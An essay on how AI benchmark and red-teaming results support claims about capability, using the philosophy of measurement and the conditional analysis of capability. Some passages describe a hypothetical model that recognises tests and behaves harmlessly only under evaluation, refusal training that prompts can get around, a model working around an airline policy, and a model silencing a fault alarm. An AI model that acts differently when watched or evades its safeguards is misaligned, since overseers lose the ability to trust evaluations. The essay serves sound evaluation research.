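# From AI test results to claims about real-world capability

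## Test results and the claims drawn from them

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an instruction to another program. The companies that train the most capable models cannot fully predict what a new one will be good or bad at, so they test it, as do outside researchers. Customers, journalists and governments treat the results as evidence of what the model will do once people depend on it. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks and red-teaming.

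### Tests, models and systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems that human engineers have confirmed to be solvable, and the score is the share that a model solves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, adopts a definition in which the test data and metric are also "conceptualised as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". So whoever builds a benchmark already has in mind a claim that goes beyond the items, and even an accurate score does not establish whether the items support that claim.

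Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations in which a system does something harmful or unwanted. A benchmark gives every model the same items, whereas a red-teamer can change approach in response to what the system does. Red-teaming produces a collection of successful attacks, and testers sometimes summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that these rates, like any other measurement, must be shown to measure what they are meant to measure, and that running the same procedure on two systems is not enough.

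Hardly anyone uses a model by itself. In tests and in use, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, prompts, memory and retries, and limits computation. The system that users interact with is the model together with its harness, safeguards and access rules. Deployment is the use of that system by real users on their own tasks.

These distinctions affect test scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the wording of the prompt among many set-up choices that can change a score. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model's score on a research task rose from 70.48% to 85.30% when the company added techniques for managing the model's memory and for handing work to helper models. Safeguards can instead reduce what users get from a model. Anthropic set up the safeguards of Claude Opus 5, a successor from July 2026, to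 allow searches for security flaws in source code but block them in compiled programs. Ordinary users are therefore not supposed to have access to any ability the model has to find flaws in compiled programs.

### Five claims from one score

Take an invented example. A model repairs 80% of 500 software faults, and automated tests judge whether each repair has worked. A firm reads the result and concludes that the model can maintain the firm's code. (The score resembles the real one on SWE-bench Verified; the firm and its reasoning are made up.) At least five claims are in play, from the weakest to the strongest:

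1. The model passed these items. It repaired 400 of these 500 faults.
2. It would pass similar items. Given 500 more faults that somebody had collected in the same way, it would repair about 80% of them.
3. It has the capability. It can repair software faults.
4. It will perform reliably in deployment. It will repair faults dependably in the firm's own code, with the firm's tools and staff.
5. It will change what people or organisations achieve. The firm will end up with better software, or with the same software for less work.

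Even the claim about the 400 repairs can mislead, because a model can reach a right answer in the wrong way. Anthropic found an example in Opus 4.5's response to a question from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model's working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which equals 60,671, but it gave 237 as its answer. That was correct, so the item counts as passed. Anthropic investigated and found that its filters had missed rephrased AIME questions and official solutions in the training data.

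Drawing conclusions from these faults about others like them goes beyond description to inference. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* separates reasoning about particular instances from reasoning about the population they come from, which is the job of statistics. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an easy case. If a system correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardised set, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. But they also point out that real tasks do not come from standardised sets. The firm's faults come from its customers' odd habits, its engineers' mistakes and its suppliers' updates.

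A claim about capability goes further still. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which testers can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook), from a construct, which testers can only infer from behaviour (mathematical reasoning). They think it is a modest leap from a system solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems to the conclusion that it will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is a much larger leap to conclude that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and some awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence of those. The claim that a system can repair software faults falls somewhere between these two conclusions, and exactly where depends on what one means by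 a capability.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the take-home exam it uses for performance engineering applicants, and the model scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human applicant ever had. Anthropic added that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that develop over years. It also used a method that makes several attempts and selects among them, so the score does not establish how reliably the model would work for a customer who runs it once.

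The claim about what organisations achieve with a model requires a comparison with what the same people would have done without it, which test scores don't include. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. Meimandi and colleagues attribute this failure to which aspects of performance the tests measure.

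The five claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger claim can be supported without first establishing each weaker one. If scores on these 500 faults had a good record of predicting how well models perform inside firms, the firm could rely on that record without settling what capability the score reflects. Salaudeen and colleagues take this point from the test theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen. The point is fair, but it does not help this firm, which has no such record.

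### Can, does and cannot

A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions if its behaviour were directed at the task. A propensity is how often the model does something in a given range of situations, whatever else it could do. People easily confuse the two, partly because a single test can provide evidence about both.

In an airline test in the Opus 4.5 system card, the model plays a customer service agent under a policy that forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, and it is supposed to refuse such requests. Opus 4.5 sometimes upgraded the passenger to a better cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for better cabins. The scoring rule counted this as a failure. The launch announcement calls the workaround insightful and legitimate, while the system card more cautiously describes a gap between the letter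 and the spirit of the instructions.

As evidence of capability the episode is favourable, since the model read a policy closely and planned several steps ahead. As evidence of propensity it should give an airline pause. And the low mark was no sign that the model was unable to refuse, because once Anthropic reworded the policy to state its purpose, the behaviour went away. (On a version of the test with this and other defects corrected, the score rose from about 70% to 87.8%.)

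Claims about what a system can do also need different support from claims about what it cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that success on a task conclusively establishes a lower bound on what the system can do. Given the AIME answer, "conclusively" is a little strong, because a success may have come from memory. A success that did not come from memory is still much stronger evidence than a failure, because a different prompt, better tools or further training might have turned the failure into a success.

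Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting security flaws. In the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model had not changed, so treating the 5% as the limit of its ability would have been badly wrong. By the same reasoning, the hundred faults that the invented model left unrepaired do not show that it cannot repair them, and a red team that finds no successful attack has not shown that none exists.

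### What the firm has taken for granted

With these distinctions in hand, the firm's conclusion turns out to rest on a good many things that nobody told it:

- The automated tests recognise a good repair. A patch can pass every test and break something that no test covers.
- The model did not meet these faults, or their published repairs, during training.
- The 500 faults resemble the firm's own in programming language, age, size and difficulty. Faults that come with an automated test for their repair may well be the tidier ones.
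- Repairing faults stands in for maintenance. Maintaining code also means working out what a vague complaint refers to, deciding what to leave alone, and keeping the program intelligible to the next engineer.
- The firm will run the model in a harness as good as the testers' harness, with as many retries and as much computation.
- One failure in five is tolerable, and somebody will notice which one it is. In the benchmark the tests pick out the failures. In the firm's code there may be no such tests.
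- The model will do, with access to live code, what it did in the test. A model that can write a proper repair might also silence the alarm that reports the fault, and the score gives no rate for that.
- Checking the repairs will take the engineers less time than writing them would have.

Some of these claims may well be true. They are far more likely to be true for a firm with thorough tests of its own and code much like the benchmark's than for a firm with neither. But the 80% result is the same for both firms, so any difference in how well the claims are supported has to come from other evidence.

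### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

Real developers make leaps like this in public. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, gave an example in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, shortly after Opus 4.5 launched in late 2025. One row of Anthropic's results table was labeled graduate-level reasoning, and the evidence was a score of 87% on a test called GPQA. Reuel added that many other developers do the same.

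Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions on which the experts did well and most of the outsiders answered incorrectly. Random guessing on this subset would score about 25%.

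Reuel described the full set, but the system card shows that the 87.0% comes from the Diamond subset. The 65% scored by experts with doctorates is for all 448 questions. Questions were chosen for Diamond partly because experts answered them correctly, which raises the experts' score on that subset. The model's lead over them is therefore smaller than the 22-point gap between the two scores.

Reuel objected that GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in three fields and does not necessarily test reasoning, so the jump from score to label is "way too broad". She imagined two users reading the same table, one who wants to know whether the model can write a research paper and another who wants to know whether it can help with high school homework. The 87% score has very different relevance to those two questions.

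In *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded three claims that people draw from GPQA scores. They found mostly reasonable support for the claim that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They judged that the claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions without answer options. They found the claim of general reasoning ability largely unsupported. To support it, testers would have to show, among other things, that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science. They call their grades subjective, but their reasons are easy to check, and the verdict on general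 reasoning does not look borderline.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that GPQA's creators designed the test for experiments on scalable oversight, not to measure reasoning. Such experiments study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers even experts find hard to verify, so the questions had to resist a web search. But a model that absorbed a hard-to-find fact in training can recall it without much reasoning. Baack and colleagues also report that the questions in Diamond are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology.

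Their study covers 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025, and GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among the Western developers. It also shows how loosely developers label tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the release announcements presented it that way. Others presented it as evidence of reasoning, of skill at agent tasks and, in one case, of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Benchmark creators are not always much clearer. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and, according to Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what their benchmark was meant to measure.

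## How observations are tied to theoretical claims

A model's reasoning ability, if it has one, cannot be observed, unlike the number of GPQA questions it answered correctly. Physicists and psychologists had to connect claims about what they observed to claims about what they could not observe long before AI developers did, and twentieth-century philosophers worked out in some detail what that connection requires.

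### Concepts as operations

The simplest proposal is operationalism, the view that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which scientists measure it. Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, set it out in 1927. Length, for example, is what someone finds by laying a rod along an object repeatedly and counting. On this view, observations need no further link to theoretical claims. Operationalism grew partly out of Bridgman's laboratory work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. He therefore had good reason to wonder what a statement about pressure meant where nobody could measure it.

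The drawback is that every new test defines a new property. Nobody can lay a rod from the earth to the moon, so astronomers time a light signal instead, and Bridgman accepted that they were using a different concept of length. He let scientists keep one word for both concepts where both methods can be used and give the same numbers, but only as a practical convenience. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, when one aim of science is to describe many phenomena with few concepts.

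The second problem, which matters more for testing, is that a method cannot be invalid if it defines its concept. If "reasoning" simply meant scoring well on GPQA, Anthropic's row label would be true by definition and Reuel's complaint about it would make no sense. Likewise, GPT-4 Turbo would have had one exploit-writing ability in its original harness and another in Naptime, so the original test could not have underestimated its ability. I doubt that many people who run these tests believe this.

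Bridgman later conceded that he had gone too far. Psychologists still name a procedure to stand for a concept, but only provisionally. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, used the time since a rat's last feeding to stand for its hunger, without claiming that this was all hunger was.

### The match that nobody put in water

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Rudolf Carnap found a different problem, which concerns dispositions. These are properties, such as "fragile" and "soluble", that describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions. Capabilities look like dispositions too, so the problem also applies to them.

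The obvious definition of "soluble" is that a thing is soluble in water if, whenever someone puts it in water, it dissolves. Write S(x) for "x is soluble", W(x, t) for "x is in water at time t" and D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t". The definition is then:

> S(x) ↔ for every t: W(x, t) → D(x, t)

In the logic that Carnap used, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true when A never happens. This causes a problem if "soluble" is defined as "dissolves whenever it is put in water". Carnap gives the example of a wooden match that he burnt completely yesterday. The match was never in water and never will be, so the definition makes it soluble. Likewise, if "secure" means that a system resists whenever someone attacks it, then a system that nobody has ever attacked is secure.

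Carnap's repair was to put the test condition at the front:

> For every x and t: W(x, t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x, t))

If someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap called this a reduction sentence. It has no consequences for the burnt match, which falls into what he called a "region of indeterminateness". Carnap thought scientists are right not to close that region by decree, counting everything untested as soluble or everything untested as not soluble, because they would have to revoke the decree as soon as they learned more. They can instead shrink the region with laws, such as the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. Other pieces of wood do not dissolve, so by this law the match was not soluble. A substance that nobody has ever put in water stays in the region.

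*Dispositional Properties* (1967) later traced part of the trouble to an ambiguity in negation and distinguished "not soluble" from "insoluble". There is a similar distinction between a model that has failed a test and one that lacks the ability.

Carnap also allowed for one test that establishes a property and a separate test that establishes its absence. A single test can serve both purposes only if failing it is as informative as passing it. The exploit test that GPT-4 Turbo mostly failed before Naptime did not meet this condition.

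### Bridge principles and their hidden conditions

Hempel gave a more general account, in which a scientific theory has internal principles and bridge principles. Internal principles describe underlying things and the laws they obey, and bridge principles relate those things to phenomena that people already know how to describe. Michigan Tech's *Theories in Science* summarises Hempel as holding that a theory without bridge principles would explain nothing and could not be tested. Carnap's reduction sentences are one kind of bridge principle.

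Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, worked through an example that shows how little such bridges can bear by themselves:

1. Iron filings cling to a metal bar. This is an observation.
2. So the bar is a magnet.
3. So if someone breaks it in two, both halves will be magnets.
4. So if the halves hang close together on long threads, they will swing into a straight line. This is a prediction that anyone can check.

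Iron filings clinging to a bar don't prove that it is a magnet, because the bar might be lead with glue on it, or somebody might have hidden a magnet under the board it lies on. Even if the bar is a magnet, breaking it at a high temperature might demagnetise the halves, and a draught or a strong magnetic field nearby would keep them from lining up. Hempel called the assumptions that rule out such cases provisoes. The inference depends on them, but people rarely state them. Because they concern the particular case, nobody can add them to the theory once and for all.

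Hempel rejected the suggestion that the inferences simply hold with high probability, because the theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often draughts interfere. Existing theories of AI likewise contain no figures for how often a correct answer comes from memory. The AIME answer that Opus 4.5 reached through faulty working resembles the lead bar with glue on it, in that the expected sign appeared without the expected cause. Most of the invented firm's assumptions were provisoes, and the test theorist Michael Kane later built an approach to validity around stating and checking assumptions like these.

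### How thermometers escaped a circle

In Hempel's example, people already have other ways of finding out whether something is a magnet. It is harder to link observations to a quantity that nobody has yet measured. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Suppose scientists want to know a quantity X, such as temperature. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do that, they need a law, X = f(Y). But they cannot test the law without comparing values of Y with values of X, which they don't yet have.

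Bas van Fraassen discusses this difficulty as the problem of coordination, in which the questions of what counts as measuring a quantity and what the quantity is cannot be settled separately. Bridgman had noticed the difficulty too. In a passage quoted in Chang's *Notes to Operationalism* (2019), he describes a vicious circle in which extremely short times have meaning only through the equations of electrodynamics, and physicists can test those equations only by measuring time and space.

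Thermometry was once stuck in such a circle. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers to his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer.

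They solved this problem by starting with a simpler instrument, a sealed tube of liquid with no numbers on it. People can feel large differences in warmth, and the tube agreed with touch in most clear cases. It was also steadier than touch, so people came to trust it even where the two disagreed. It could not give a temperature, but it could show that one thing was warmer than another, or that something had stayed the same. That was enough to compare candidates for fixed points. These comparisons showed that the boiling point of water varies with the vessel and the air pressure, and that steam is a better standard than the water itself.

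Fixed points don't determine the temperatures between them. Makers who mark 0 and 100 on a thermometer and divide the space between into equal parts assume that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, according to figures from Chang's book that the NYU notes reproduce. An operationalist can accept that these are three kinds of temperature. A conventionalist can choose one liquid as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist, who thinks that there is one true temperature, has to find out which thermometer is right, if any, and so faces Chang's problem.

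In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers for comparability, a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a body has only one temperature at a time, two thermometers of the same type must agree about it, so a type whose thermometers disagree is unreliable. Regnault could apply this test without knowing the true temperature or how the fluid in the thermometer expands with temperature. Mercury thermometers failed it at higher temperatures because the glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers agreed well with one another even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

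Comparability can rule out an instrument but cannot show that it is right, because all instruments of one type may share an error. According to the NYU notes, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, and he tested only up to about 340°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay. Chang judges that each of the rival methods favoured by Wedgwood's critics was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Later in the nineteenth century, physicists used thermodynamics to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. They then used this definition to correct the air thermometer, which had helped them reach it. Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, describes coordination as a gradual process of this kind, in which scientists improve their models of the quantity and the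 instrument together.

AI testers can use Regnault's test without knowing any model's true ability. If two teams write reasoning benchmarks to the same specification and the benchmarks rank models differently, something is wrong with the specification. Agreement is encouraging, but the rankings could also agree because both sets of questions leaked into the training data.

### When a prediction fails

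The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine are known for the point that a false prediction does not by itself refute the hypothesis behind it. A hypothesis H entails a prediction O only together with background assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If O is false, then H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Hempel thought the problem was worse, because when provisoes are involved, even H and the assumptions together may not entail O.

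The airline test from the Opus 4.5 system card fits this pattern. If the model followed its instructions, it should have refused to change the cheapest tickets, but it found a way to change them. The model may not follow instructions, or the policy may not have expressed what its writer intended. Anthropic changed the wording of the policy, and the behaviour stopped. Naptime did the same with the harness. Experimenters can often address Duhem and Quine's point in this way, by varying one assumption and holding the rest fixed. But someone could also misuse the point to defend the claim that a model is capable of anything, by blaming every failed test on a bad prompt. That explanation becomes credible once somebody finds a better prompt and the model succeeds.

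In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how anyone could validate a test of something like anxiety, for which there was no agreed external standard. They argued that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect observations with one another, constructs with observations, and constructs with other constructs. Testers validate a test by checking the network's predictions. According to Cronbach and Meehl, when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed.

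This solves the operationalist's problem with validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a method of measuring a concept can be valid or invalid only if the concept means more than the method, and that the rest of the network supplies the extra meaning. David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), even argued that new theoretical terms can be defined, roughly as names for whatever plays the role the theory describes.

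For AI, the weakness is that the networks contain few predictions. The exams and other reasoning tasks that Salaudeen and colleagues wanted to compare with GPQA would add more. But a model with an enormous memory for scientific text might also do well on all of those. If every prediction in the network is the same for memory as for reasoning, the network can't establish that the construct is reasoning. Testers need predictions that differ between the two, for instance about problems whose solutions nobody has yet published.

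### Does the property have to exist?

Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist, thinks a network is not enough. In 2004 he and his colleagues proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid by this definition because warmth makes its liquid expand. A test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning ability exists in the systems tested and differences in it cause differences in their scores.

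Even for someone who needs only useful predictions, knowing what causes a score can help them foresee when it will stop being a good predictor. Suppose models with better chess scores also draft better contracts, simply because developers with more money build models that are better at both. A law firm could choose a model by its chess score and do quite well. But if a developer then trained a small model heavily on chess, the firm might buy it for its high score and get bad contracts, because the conditions that made the score a good predictor had changed.

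Hempel's provisoes give a related reason to take unobservable things seriously. Even if a theory is only a device for turning observations into predictions, its users need to know the conditions under which it can be used. For a theory of magnets, those conditions have to mention other magnetic fields, which are themselves theoretical. Hempel saw this as some support for realism.

On Borsboom's realist definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Language models may have no single attribute that deserves the name "reasoning". No test of reasoning would then be valid, though some scores might still be good guides to which model to buy. Realism therefore requires more than many users need. But AI models change every few months, so the conditions behind a correlation rarely stay the same for long. I think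 this makes asking what causes the scores more useful in AI than it might be elsewhere.

### What writers on AI have made of this

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) describes capabilities as hidden factors that cause differences in test performance, and he holds that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. His description comes close to the conditional analysis of capability (roughly, that a model can do what it succeeds at when its output is directed at doing it). It also risks reification, which is treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. Burden does not think that this is always a mistake, since gravity is also a construct, and a very good one. A construct is justified if people share an understanding of it and its tests are valid for the subjects being tested. A human intelligence test is not valid for a dog, which would score zero at least partly because it cannot read.

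His maze example shows the advantage of a well-behaved construct. Adding easy mazes to a test raises a system's success rate but should not change the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. The example works because maze size is easy to measure, but there is no equally good measure of how much reasoning a question takes.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, asks for a formal theory built from three parts: the representational theory of measurement, the branch of mathematics called measure theory, and metrology (the science of units and standards) combined with psychometrics. The representational theory has the most immediate bite. It treats measurement as assigning numbers that preserve an observed relation. For capability, this means a function φ such that

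> φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when system a is at least as capable as system b

A single number per system can represent the relation "at least as capable as" only if the relation meets two conditions. If a is at least as capable as b, and b is at least as capable as c, then a must be at least as capable as c. Any two systems must also be comparable. If one model is better at chemistry and another is better at law, neither is at least as capable as the other overall unless someone decides how to weigh chemistry against law. Anyone can still average the scores, but the average reflects a choice of weights.

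Perrier also claims that what AI *is* depends on how people choose to measure it. This does not follow from his plausible premise that measurement determines what people can say about AI systems. For example, Regnault's preference for air over mercury in thermometers did not change how mercury expands.

Measurement can, however, change AI in a way that has no counterpart in thermometry. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that developers build systems to do well on benchmarks, and that researchers then come to understand the capability as whatever those systems do. Kalaitzidis wants benchmarks that a system can pass only if it has the right internal mechanism, not if it gets the same answers another way. This criterion is very demanding, because a system could pass any fixed list of questions by storing the answers.

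### Two imaginary models

A thought experiment turns this into a general argument against relying on behaviour alone. In it, testers want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. They give the model a set of inputs and look only at the outputs.

In one version, the model gives dangerous answers to everything in the set, but it is a look-up table that contains only an entry for each test input, so it has no such capability outside the test. In the other version, the model gives only harmless answers because it recognises the test inputs and passes them to a component that produces such answers. It uses its full abilities on all other inputs. The testers' conclusion is false in both versions, although every observation was correct.

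The examples are deliberately unrealistic, but anyone who objects that real models are not like this needs evidence for that claim. If their only evidence comes from observing other outputs, they are relying on the same kind of evidence that is in dispute.

The argument is logically sound. Any finite set of observations is compatible with different behaviour in unobserved cases, and this is as true of matches as of models. But people know more about a model than its outputs, and some of that knowledge is fairly strong evidence against a look-up table. If testers write new questions after the developer has fixed the model's parameters, and keep those questions secret, a table could contain the answers only by luck. Random guessing would get 20 new four-option questions all right about once in a trillion attempts. This reply depends on knowing when the parameters were fixed and whether the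 questions stayed secret, and nobody can learn either from the model's outputs.

Success on new questions shows that the model does more than recite. If the testers draw those questions at random from a larger collection, the result also supports a claim about the whole collection. A model that failed on 1% of the collection would get through 300 random questions without a failure only about 5% of the time. Neither inference extends to questions of a different sort. Carnap could settle the case of the burnt match because he had a law about substances and other wood to test. Two copies of a model with the same parameters are like two pieces of the same substance, so a test of one is good evidence about the other in the same set-up. There is no comparable law about which tasks belong together, so nobody can infer in the same way that a model that succeeds in chemistry will succeed in running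 a laboratory.

New questions are much less effective against the model that recognises tests, because it may recognise them by their style. If testers drew their questions at random from real users' requests and ran them in the same setting, the model would have no way to tell the test from real use. This is hardly possible for biological weapons, because very few real requests are relevant. Testers would instead need training records that show whether anything rewarded the model for behaving differently under test, or an examination of the model's internal workings. Such evidence can make the hidden component very unlikely. How unlikely depends on how well researchers understand training and model internals, and a long run of harmless answers does not improve that understanding.

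## What it means for a model to have a capability

Under a good definition of capability, the imaginary look-up table from the weapons test would lack the capability and the imaginary model with the hidden component would have it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, based their definition on philosophers' work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted this definition. The hard part is saying what "tried" and "reliably" mean for a program, and under which conditions it has to succeed.

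To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, a researcher needs queries, such as the pair (23, 34), and a success condition, here that the answer equals the sum. The researcher also needs a prompting strategy, which turns each query into text the model can take in, such as "What is 23 + 34?". Harding and Sharadin count the prompting strategy among the background conditions of the test, along with the method for picking each next word from the model's output and the rest of the harness.

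### Luck, bad light and battered vases

The simplest test would give the model one query under one set of background conditions and credit it with the ability if it succeeded. Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements from this test's flaws. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who is asked to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

The first requirement is reliability, because Kevin might be right about one vase by luck. To show that reliability matters for machines, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model could, but if it chose among 50,000 tokens, a particular ten-token answer would come up only about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. It might one day print a proof, but nobody would say that this makes it capable of proving theorems.

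Kevin might also have the ability and fail to show it, because the room is dark or he is distracted. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists call the ability itself competence and its display performance. Similarly, a poor prompt can keep a language model from showing an ability it has. So an account of capability has to explain how the ability can stay the same while the score changes with the prompt.

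Even a perfect record would not show that Kevin can identify forgeries, because he might have succeeded by coincidence. He might have seen all these vases before, with their labels, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a real system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs, but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when McCoy and colleagues tested it on examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer.

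### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who build and test models rely, without saying so, on what they call the orthodox analysis:

> M can do X ↔ there are background conditions in which M reliably succeeds at X

The orthodox analysis meets the requirement of reliability. It also allows for competence without performance, since a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. But it can count a model as capable when its answers are right only by coincidence. Suppose a tester writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. A prompting strategy could put the right sum into the instruction for every pair of numbers. Any model that can copy a number would then be right every time, and under the orthodox analysis it would count as able to add.

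Their alternative adds a condition:

> M can do X ↔ there are background conditions in which M reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is directed at X

An output is directed at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. The idea comes from the conditional analysis of human ability, under which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abilities*, 2010). Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the condition that aiming at X best explains the output, and do not claim that a model has intentions or a will.

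If aiming at X really explains an output, it should also predict what the model would do with a different input. This gives a test with two parts:

- Changes to the input that matter to X change the output.
- Changes to the input that do not matter to X leave the output the same.

In an addition problem, replacing 23 with 24 changes the correct answer, but writing "plus" instead of the plus sign does not. The table shows what to expect when the original answer is 57.

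| Instruction before the question | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No: the sum changed and the answer did not |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No: the sum stayed the same and the answer did not |

One rewording may not be enough, because a model that really chose at random among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would still repeat its 57 one time in eleven. The tester should therefore try several. The tester can also check whether the model is copying the number in the instruction by replacing that 57 with 61. If it is copying, it should then answer 61.

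By this test, a model can count as trying to add even if its answers are wrong. For example, a model that doesn't carry might answer 52 to 27 + 35 and 53 to 27 + 36, however the tester phrases the questions.

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into an evaluation protocol:

1. Choose a way of testing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and repeat the next two steps for each.
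3. Run every query through the model.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard every output that is not directed at X.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. If there is no such set, it cannot.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums under one prompt and answers 400 of them with jokes. If it gets 590 of the other 600 right, the success rate that counts towards its capability is 98%, although an ordinary benchmark would report 59%. But if it joked 997 times and got the other three sums right, its 100% success rate would be weak evidence that it can add. A model that adds correctly only half the time would get all three right one time in eight, and the three sums might have been unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against claims about ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

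Here too, a negative verdict is weaker evidence than a positive one, because testers have only searched the sets of conditions they thought of.

### A model that refuses

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place. This training involves few updates compared with the earlier training, a little further training easily undoes it, and some prompts get around it. On their account, the model tries to produce hate speech far less often, but still succeeds when it tries. The protocol discards the refusals, so they don't count as evidence of inability.

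This makes capability and propensity easy to separate in principle. If a model never succeeds without trying, then:

> P(success) = P(tries) × P(success, given that it tries)

A model that attempts a task 2% of the time and succeeds in 95% of those attempts has an overall success rate of 1.9%, the same as a model that attempts it 95% of the time and succeeds in 2% of those attempts. The difference matters to the owner of a dangerous system, because a new prompt might be enough to make the first model succeed almost always.

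The effect also appears in harmless tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one doesn't know about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends this work to more traits and describes how testers can use prompts to move a model up or down a scale for each trait.

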